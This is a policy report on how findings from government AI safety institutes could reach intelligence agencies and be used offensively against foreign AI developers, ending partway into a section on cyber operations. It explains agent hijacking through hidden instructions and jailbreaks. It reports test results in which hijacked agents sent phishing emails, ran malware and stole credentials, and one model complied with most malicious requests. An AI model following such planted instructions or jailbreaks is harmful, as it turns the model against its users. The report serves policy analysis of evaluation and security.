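# Offensive use of AI safety findings and its effect on cooperation between AI safety institutes

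## What AI safety institutes do and how they cooperate

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The first opened in late 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union linked theirs in a network that exchanges testing methods and some results. Most of this work depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, who let the institutes examine unreleased models, and from foreign counterparts, who share their findings. But each institute belongs to a government that also has intelligence and military agencies, and knowledge that helps a developer repair a model can also help someone else attack it.

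Suppose an institute in country A tests a model made by a company in country B, a friendly state whose own institute helped arrange the access. The testers find a sequence of instructions that makes the model ignore its safeguards and reveal confidential documents its users have given it. Normally they would tell the company and B's institute privately, and the company would fix the flaw. This time, A's signals intelligence agency hears of it first. Several ministries in B use the model every day, so the agency asks for the details and for a few months' delay before anyone warns the company. B's institute would probably not have helped arrange the access if it had known what A would do with the findings.

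### The institutes and their powers

AI safety institutes mainly evaluate models, using structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers may check, for example, whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to break into a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. Plain questions often don't reveal everything a model can do, so testers also use better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts to draw out its full abilities, which is called elicitation. If the developer agrees, they test the model before its release. This pre-deployment access lets the developer fix the problems they find before the model is released. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

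The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The UK government calls it the world's first. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces it to a taskforce with £100 million in funding. The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute, then from June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The newest name reflects an order by President Trump to call AI "super intelligence"; *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. Japan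 and Singapore set up institutes in the months after Britain and the US, and the EU created an AI Office with a safety unit, as the Atlantic Council noted in 2024.

Of these five, only the AI Office has a clear legal power to make a developer give it access to a model. UK AISI has no such power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes it as a centre of expertise that is "not a regulator", and warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days. In October the British government proposed a legislative clause that, according to *Britain is quietly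 seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the committee still counted the lack of access powers among ten gaps in the British framework.

CAISI also relies on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assess "adversary" systems, and coordinate with the Department of Defense and the intelligence community. The institutes of Japan and Singapore began as technical bodies for research, testing and guidance, without regulatory powers.

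The AI Office works differently because it enforces a statute, the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it wants to investigate a Union-wide risk. It may bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for refusal. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine under these rules at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests were for information,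 a milder step than demanding access to a model. The office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Christoph cites a recommendation that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

A company that suspects UK AISI or CAISI of passing its secrets to spies can stop cooperating without breaking a law on model access. In the EU, it would have to defy a formal request and risk a fine, though it could still withhold anything the request didn't cover. The AI Office's power over companies does not extend to other governments, so, like UK AISI, it cannot oblige a foreign institute to share what it knows.

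An institute's distance from the rest of its government also matters, and for CAISI, the American institute, that distance has shrunk. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials. The story also says that CAISI has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. (It did later seek comments, in November, on a draft about testing methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "uplift" is the extra help that a model gives a person with a task.) In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White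 House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's coordinator for AI. Foreign partners may well find this closeness uncomfortable, but neither the AP story nor the Reuters story describes a safety finding being passed on. The Information's White House source attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

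### The Network

The institutes' joint work began with a series of summits, the first of which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which became the basis of the Network. They promised coordination "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations.

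The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* explains that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members, and that Kenya, which had not signed, became the tenth member.

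The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members plan to share research findings and the results of their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what to share. Neither the mission statement nor the Seoul Statement restricts what a member's government may do with the information it receives. The closest either comes is the Seoul Statement's mention of "appropriate research security practices", which usually means guarding research against theft by outsiders. This gap is important in the case of countries A and B, because B's institute could complain of a breach of trust but could not point to a rule in either text that A had broken.

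A year later, in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reason, which is that the name reflects the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. That August, Kraus connected the wider retreat from the word with the Trump administration's influence, competition with China and pressure from industry. Kraus wrote before the San Diego meeting, so applying this explanation to the Network is an inference, though an easy one. The ten members stayed the same. Britain took on a new role as Network Coordinator, helping to shape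 the members' common approach to measurement and leading the drafting of shared guidance.

China has its own counterpart body but is outside the Network, so the Network's exchanges are between governments that are mostly allies. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted China's absence because China had attended the Bletchley summit. Institutes can still examine Chinese models because many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and test it without the developer's consent. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way in 2026.

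### Three forms of cooperation

Institutes share evaluation results and methods, they test models together, and they hold scientific discussions. The three expose a partner to different degrees.

Methods are the easiest to share openly. In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should define a test's purpose, make results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and keep records. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. Results are more sensitive, particularly when they describe how to defeat a safeguard. At the time of the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute published a case for transparency with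 "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold items such as test data on chemical or biological hazards and insights into jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The institute's concerns are misuse by the public and test questions leaking into training data, but its argument would apply equally to sharing with a partner government that a member did not fully trust.

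The first joint test came with the launch in San Francisco. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and the model's tendency to invent details absent from a text it was given. The main lesson in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch* is that small differences in method can change the results. The choice of model and topics was cautious, since Meta had released the model's weights, so the institutes needed no privileged access, and none of the topics would be of much use to an attacker.

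Scientific dialogue is the loosest form of cooperation. At the San Diego meeting, members held workshops alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and talked with academics and companies. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluations need clear objectives and that others should be able to repeat them. Participants left open the question of what evaluators should share, and saw a tension between openness about methods and the risk of helping others reproduce a worrying capability.

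### Safety findings, offensive use and diversion

This report uses three terms to distinguish the problem from ordinary government work. A safety finding is anything learned by testing or studying a model for risk, such as an estimate of a capability, a weakness in a safeguard, a testing method or an incident report. Offensive use means using such a finding to spy on, attack or disrupt someone else's AI project. Diversion happens when a partner or developer shares a finding for safety and someone passes it to a unit that puts it to offensive use.

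Much of the contact between institutes and security agencies is routine and defensive, and contact alone is not diversion. Institutes would find some of it hard to do without, because security agencies know more than anyone else about cyberattacks and weapons. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The aim is protection, but the centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which also spies abroad. In the United States, the fact sheet that announced the Network's San Francisco launch also announced a taskforce on AI and national security, led by the US institute, whose members included the Defense Department and the National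 Security Agency.

Defence and diversion differ in how a finding is used after it is handed over. It is defence if UK AISI tells the National Cyber Security Centre about a flaw in a foreign company's model so that the centre can warn hospitals. It becomes diversion if the same report reaches a team that exploits the flaw to read the company's internal files, even though the institute's staff did nothing unusual. Offensive use can also happen without diversion. If an intelligence agency had exploited a weakness that CAISI found in GLM-5.2, it would not have broken any confidence, because Z.ai had published the model and shared nothing in private.

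The delay that country A's agency requested is harder to classify. It does not strictly meet the definition of offensive use, because an agency that keeps a flaw in reserve has not yet used it against anyone. But it still leaves the company in B worse off, because the company keeps selling its model unaware of a flaw that a foreign government knows about.

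## What safety findings reveal and how they reach intelligence agencies

In the case of countries A and B, the agency wanted the details of a single flaw. An institute that tests unreleased models also learns how capable they are, how to draw out their full abilities, where the software around them is weak, and sometimes what has gone wrong inside the company developing them. All of this helps defenders but could also help an attacker. Some of it stays useful for years, and some only until the company's next update.

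### What each kind of finding offers

A capability estimate measures how well a model does something, usually in comparison with other models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the Chinese model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. People who protect hospital networks can use such estimates to judge what criminals will soon be able to do, and an intelligence agency can use them to decide which foreign company to break into. The GLM-5.2 estimate gives an agency only a small advantage, because anyone can download the model and measure it. An estimate for an unreleased model is more useful, since few outsiders may even know the model exists.

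*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. A thief would know where to look after hearing only that these companies were close, even without any details of the mathematics.

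Weaknesses in safeguards lose their value faster, because a developer that learns of one can retrain the model or add a filter. An attacker who learns of it first can make the model do things its developer has forbidden or, as in country A's case, obtain information that users have entrusted to it. The repair ends the attacker's advantage, which is why the agency in A asked for a few months' delay. Weaknesses in open-weight models are less useful to attackers from the start. According to NIST's (2026) summary of the GLM-5.2 tests, people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. But a company that offers the model as an online service still relies on the safeguards, so a weakness could expose its customers.

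Elicitation methods stay useful longer than flaws that a single repair can fix, because they may well work on the next model too. Suppose a model completes two out of ten practice break-ins when a tester simply asks, and six when the tester gives it extra tools and lets it try again after each failure. The higher figure shows a defender what a determined criminal could achieve, but the same technique gives an attacker a better hacking tool. Test questions pose a similar problem. The US government classifies its benchmark for hacking ability, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that this secrecy may be partly unavoidable, because malicious actors could use a detailed benchmark to assess or improve their own systems. However, methods reveal little about any one company, so a government that misused a partner's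 elicitation technique would strengthen its own hackers without exposing the developer whose model the partner had tested.

Agents depend on software that connects a model to email, files or other programs, and this software has its own flaws. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. A tester who finds that an agent is easy to hijack can advise the developer to limit what it may open or run without a person's approval. An attacker with the same knowledge can use the agent to get into whatever it has access to. That could include the developer's internal systems if the developer's engineers use the agent to write code.

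Incident and security reports are often more about the company than about the model. They may record how an intruder got in or how a model misbehaved, how long the staff took to notice, and what still needs repair. Other companies can use them to fix the same weaknesses. They are probably also the most useful findings for someone who wants to steal a model, because they show which defences failed and what the company's monitoring missed.

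### From CAISI to the NSA

In the United States, a finding can reach an intelligence agency without a leak because testers and intelligence staff officially work together. CAISI, the government's main point of contact for companies that want help with testing, also coordinates with the intelligence community to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI's assessments of "adversary" systems cover backdoors (hidden ways into a system), other covert malicious behaviour and the state of international competition in AI. CAISI's staff can therefore use a technique they learned while testing a friendly company's model when they assess a rival country's. The published mandate doesn't forbid this, and a rule against it would be hard to enforce because testers can't unlearn a technique.

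The main standing link is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the US institute announced alongside the Network's launch. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. They mostly study dangers that any government would want to understand, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but their remit also includes conventional military capabilities.

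Members of the taskforce can get very close access to a developer's model. When it announced new agreements with developers in May 2026, NIST (2026) said that companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. An NSA specialist could therefore see a result at the same time as CAISI's own staff. Diversion would then not require anyone to send a report to another agency, because the specialist could take the result back to the NSA from memory.

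In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a formal role in assessing AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consultative role in the design of the scheme. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

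One passage in the order bears directly on the case of country A. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase may refer only to the choice of covered models. But Senator Ted Budd, in a letter of 30 June, read it as also letting the director decide when it is appropriate to share the assessments (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If he is right, the head of an intelligence agency would decide when a company hears what government testers have found in its model.

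The order gives developers some protection by making the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A requirement on use could in principle forbid offensive use altogether, but outsiders cannot check whether one does, because the White House did not publish the detailed framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the framework, that models under review would stay in high-security environments, that detailed logs would record who had access, and that officials from various parts of the administration would take part. The framework covers only closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework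 was still unpublished in September. Access logs are a sensible precaution against theft of the model, but they are much less useful against diversion because they record who opened a model and not what that person later did with the knowledge.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. That would make the technical judgments more reliable, but the centres named in the paper already work for the Defense Department, so they might not reassure a foreign partner much more than the NSA does.

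Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. Budd's letter asked that CAISI be allowed to publish again. The pause was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out in mid-July. Secrecy changes who benefits from a finding. If CAISI publishes a weakness, the developer's customers can learn of it as soon as any spy does, but otherwise the only people who know may be officials and, if someone has told it, the developer.

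Three days after the order, Trump signed a directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its main purpose is to get advanced models into these agencies sooner; GovExec (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that they were adopting AI too slowly. It also calls for partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, through the NSA's AI Security Center, to protect American AI from threats such as malicious distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). The partners may share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, vet staff and strengthen the security of data centres. The memorandum separately directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten American security or competitiveness.

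The intelligence community therefore has orders to help American AI companies protect themselves and to find out what foreign ones are doing. Someone who has spent months studying how a leading AI company guards its models would be well prepared to look for gaps in a foreign competitor's defenses. The directive's privacy safeguards concern American citizens and would not protect that competitor. However, the published text does not mention CAISI or NIST, or tell anyone to use safety findings for intelligence collection. It provides for a classified annex, which could be more specific.

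At a conference in August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that access can range from using a model through the company's own service to running a copy inside a government system. Kosiba named no companies, and his remarks did not establish that any developer was yet supplying models through the pre-release scheme. VandeHei reports that by December the agency was more involved than the public knew, examining unreleased models and occasionally slowing them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not name the models.

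According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton's task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", will coordinate the government's work on AI and reach out to AI companies, among others. His appointment in October therefore brought responsibilities closer together again, with the Director of National Intelligence responsible for both intelligence on foreign AI and much of the government's contact with the domestic industry.

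Findings may also reach intelligence agencies without passing through an AI safety institute. The NSA received the encryption warning directly from the companies. Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, wants to provide a similar channel as a regular service. A preview version of its website, *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, describes it as a clearinghouse that combines findings from competing companies, removes the companies' names and prepares the results for federal decision-makers, including the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The nonprofit argues that antitrust law prevents the companies from exchanging such findings directly. If services like this grow, an AI safety institute could be blamed for a diversion of findings that began elsewhere.

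### The NSA's double role

The NSA's cybersecurity staff protect the government's national security systems and the defence industry, while its signals intelligence staff gather foreign intelligence for policymakers and the military. The head of the NSA also leads US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, so one person is in charge of cyber-defence, cyber-offence and signals intelligence (Insurance Journal, 2023).

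The NSA's AI centre belongs to the agency's defensive side. In 2023 Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, said that it would be the agency's focal point for applying insights from foreign intelligence to AI security. It has since become the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* gives its goal as defending American AI through "Intel-Driven" collaboration with industry, universities and the intelligence community. Its staff are supposed to bring a hacker's way of thinking to defence. In these descriptions, what the NSA learns by spying helps its defenders. They do not cover whether the defenders may pass a company's weaknesses to the staff who spy.

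There is a good case for combining the two missions, because people who break into foreign networks know which defences cause them trouble and can often recognise another state's methods. The drawback is that the agency must choose whether to report each new flaw so that it can be repaired or keep it secret and exploit it, and either choice serves one of its missions. An outsider who knows only that the NSA has received a finding cannot tell which it will choose.

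The encryption case is the best recent example because much is known about what happened next. The administration asked the companies to pause the work. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, followed by specific guidelines on protecting data. These steps are consistent with defence, but the NSA also specialises in breaking codes, and a mathematical shortcut through encryption would be as useful to it as to China. VandeHei reports no sign that the agency has used the companies' work to break codes, and calls the episode an example of smart, proactive thinking.

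### Britain and France

When UK AISI was renamed in February 2025, it also gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research organisation of the Ministry of Defence. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect that UK AISI would examine the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks could approve systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also called for evaluations that are insulated from partnerships with industry. This criticism is about weak testing of systems that Britain itself would use, not about Dstl using UK AISI's findings against foreign developers, although the partnership presumably makes it easier for military scientists to learn of those findings.

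UK AISI's clearest link to espionage is its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, whose parent, GCHQ, combines defence and foreign intelligence much as the NSA does. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024) says that Britain had created a process for working with its security services before the US set up a comparable one in October 2024, and that it may have been further along in conducting sensitive evaluations. In these public accounts, GCHQ has no formal power like the NSA director's to decide which models fall under a testing scheme. A finding could probably reach British intelligence just as easily, but through working relationships that leave less of a paper trail than an executive order.

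In France, the national defence and security secretariat, which serves the prime minister, coordinates the institute's work. This places the institute nearer the centre of the security administration than UK AISI, which is part of the science and technology department. However, the secretariat also oversees ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which protects networks and is not an intelligence service. Other bodies handle foreign espionage. Sending a finding to France's cyber defenders therefore does not put it in the hands of an agency that also spies, whereas it would in Britain or the US, though the French government could still pass it on.

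### Reasons for the links

To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know what is hard about building one, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Zelikow and colleagues compare the problem with vaccine research, in which scientists must handle and sometimes develop dangerous pathogens in laboratories with elaborate safeguards. They expect that work on AI threats and countermeasures may likewise require classified information, law enforcement records or data from government systems. Testers could not bring such material into an ordinary office, so Zelikow and colleagues see a need for secure computing and mention plans to expand it at the Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories.

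They also argue that product safety and defence are different challenges that overlap in evaluation work. A test of whether a company's model can find flaws in software also shows what a hostile state could do with a similar model. But their broad idea of defence also includes the US and its allies detecting dangerous AI that hostile states develop by methods unlike any private company's, which seems to require intelligence on foreign AI projects. They insist that the intermediary institution must protect companies' intellectual property, but they propose a coalition of friendly governments that is deliberately close to intelligence agencies.

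VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. In his letter, Budd also praised the agency's cybersecurity expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. Executive Order 14409 set a 30-day deadline for creating a clearinghouse in which the government and willing companies find software flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. This could spare companies from each discovering the same flaw. The clearinghouse would also temporarily hold a list of unrepaired flaws, and the order gives the NSA a consultative role in setting up the clearinghouse.

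These are better reasons for bringing intelligence knowledge to the testers than for giving agencies everything the testers learn. A weapons expert doesn't need to know how a developer guards its servers to tell CAISI which answers from a model would be dangerous. Testers do sometimes have to share a finding, as when a cyber agency needs the details of a flaw to warn hospitals. But the agency could usually warn them and tell the developer at the same time.

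### Evidence of offensive use

None of these orders, agency statements and news reports describes anyone using an institute's finding in an operation against a foreign AI developer. The closest case is in a New York Times report relayed by Defense One. According to current and former officials, the NSA has been trying out versions of Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, under special arrangements that survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The agency uses it to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA is using a model rather than an institute's finding about one, and the report does not mention AI developers among the targets.

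Safety findings therefore have a route to intelligence agencies, but its use is unproven. The lack of public reports is weak evidence either way, because intelligence agencies rarely announce their operations and the government has classified or withheld much of the American testing process. An agency may not need this route, since it can download an open-weight model and look for weaknesses itself, and it has its own ways of spying on a foreign company.

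Much of what CAISI learns through its agreements with developers concerns American models, which the NSA has strong reasons to protect. A finding would be useful against a foreign developer only if it came from tests of a foreign model, concerned a weakness that American and foreign models share, or came from a partner institute. The last case is the most serious for the Network, because the partner would have shared the finding in confidence, and it might concern a company in the partner's own country.

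## How governments act against foreign AI developers

A safety finding is only worth diverting to offensive use if a government wants to act against a foreign developer. The United States already acts against foreign developers in mild ways, by publishing unfavourable test results and accusing Chinese companies by name. It has also ordered its intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI, and China spies on American technology. The most severe measure, sabotage of a rival's AI project, is still only a proposal.

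### Published evaluations

The mildest measure is to test a rival's model and publish the results, as CAISI did in September 2025 with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had surprised American policymakers that January. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

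The differences in security were larger. When testers tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

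Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that the result showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The measurements are better supported than Lutnick's conclusion. The gap between 8 and 94 percent is probably too wide to come from small differences in method, and anyone can download R1-0528 and try to jailbreak it. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article on Chinese cyberattacks, offers some outside support. It cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm that watched hackers affiliated with the Chinese state adopt DeepSeek and other open-source models. TeamT5's chief analyst said that DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails". However, developers often train their models to resist well-known jailbreaks, so the American models might do worse against a new one.

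Some of the other results are less solid. NIST's summary gives the hijacking result as a ratio without the rates, and 12 percent against 1 percent would be a much smaller danger than 60 percent against 5. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use rests on a comparison with a single American model, which was 35 percent cheaper on average for similar performance. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That may well be true, but deciding whether a narrative is misleading takes more judgment than checking whether an agent sent a phishing email.

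Lutnick's warning about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models. Foreign AI also includes models from allied countries, such as those of the French company Mistral. France's institute belongs to the same Network as CAISI, and French officials could reasonably take the warning as an advertisement for American products.

CAISI continued testing Chinese models in 2026. Its July assessment rated GLM-5.2 level with an American model about six months older, which is hard to reconcile with "trailing far behind". This suggests that the testers do not simply produce the results their superiors would like. Politics may have more influence over which results CAISI publishes. The assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model, came out despite the pause in CAISI's public reports, but one exception is not enough to establish a policy.

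None of this is offensive use. CAISI did not break into or disrupt anything, and it published the results, so DeepSeek could also read about its models' weaknesses.

### The distillation advisory

A year after the DeepSeek study, American agencies accused Chinese developers of taking capabilities from American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale and to how the companies gained access. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of intermediaries that helps them get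 round regional restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, but don't accuse it of giving the orders. China rejected the accusations, although talks between the two governments continued.

Some of the charges are very specific. For example, the agencies say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. Details like this presumably come from the American companies' records. But the lists of models contain mistakes. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can run without bypassing a restriction.

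These mistakes are a reason to be careful with the details, though they do not refute the main accusation. The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy, is also the hardest to check. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. To measure how much distillation contributed to a Chinese model, they would need to know how its developer trained it and what else went into it.

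The advisory is mostly defensive. It recommends that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. Altering answers would mildly disrupt Chinese companies' work, but a company can reasonably refuse its best service to customers who break its rules. The agencies also want allied nations to share information. An allied institute could then end up helping to build a case against Chinese developers, including some whose models it tests for safety.

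### Espionage

Unlike distillers, who misuse a service that a company sells, spies go after things it doesn't sell, such as a model's parameters or unpublished research. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Their judgment is about how well American companies guard their models and does not establish that China has stolen one.

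Lee describes a better-documented campaign, though its known victims were government bodies. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains of two hacking platforms. The group behind them worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The group was active from May 2018 to June 2026, and in September 2024 it hacked Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Lee does not report that the group took any AI research.

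Two months after those intrusions, ten Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health joined CAISI's TRAINS taskforce. The intruders may not have entered any of those ten laboratories, but each additional agency that holds CAISI's findings gives foreign spies another place to look for them. A finding could therefore reach Chinese intelligence even if American officials used it only for defence.

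Trump's June memorandum orders American intelligence agencies to collect foreign AI technologies, but the results are secret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, suggests that the US has watched China's AI progress closely since about 2015. Even so, R1 surprised senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations. The commentary notes that open models give American analysts a good view of what Chinese companies release, but that these companies are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. American agencies may therefore know much less about their unreleased work.

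### Cyber operations and the AI Force

An agency with access to a foreign network can spy on the network's owner or disrupt the owner's work. The NSA's trials of Anthropic's Mythos, described earlier, are the most direct public evidence that an American agency is exploring the use of AI to find ways into rival states' networks.

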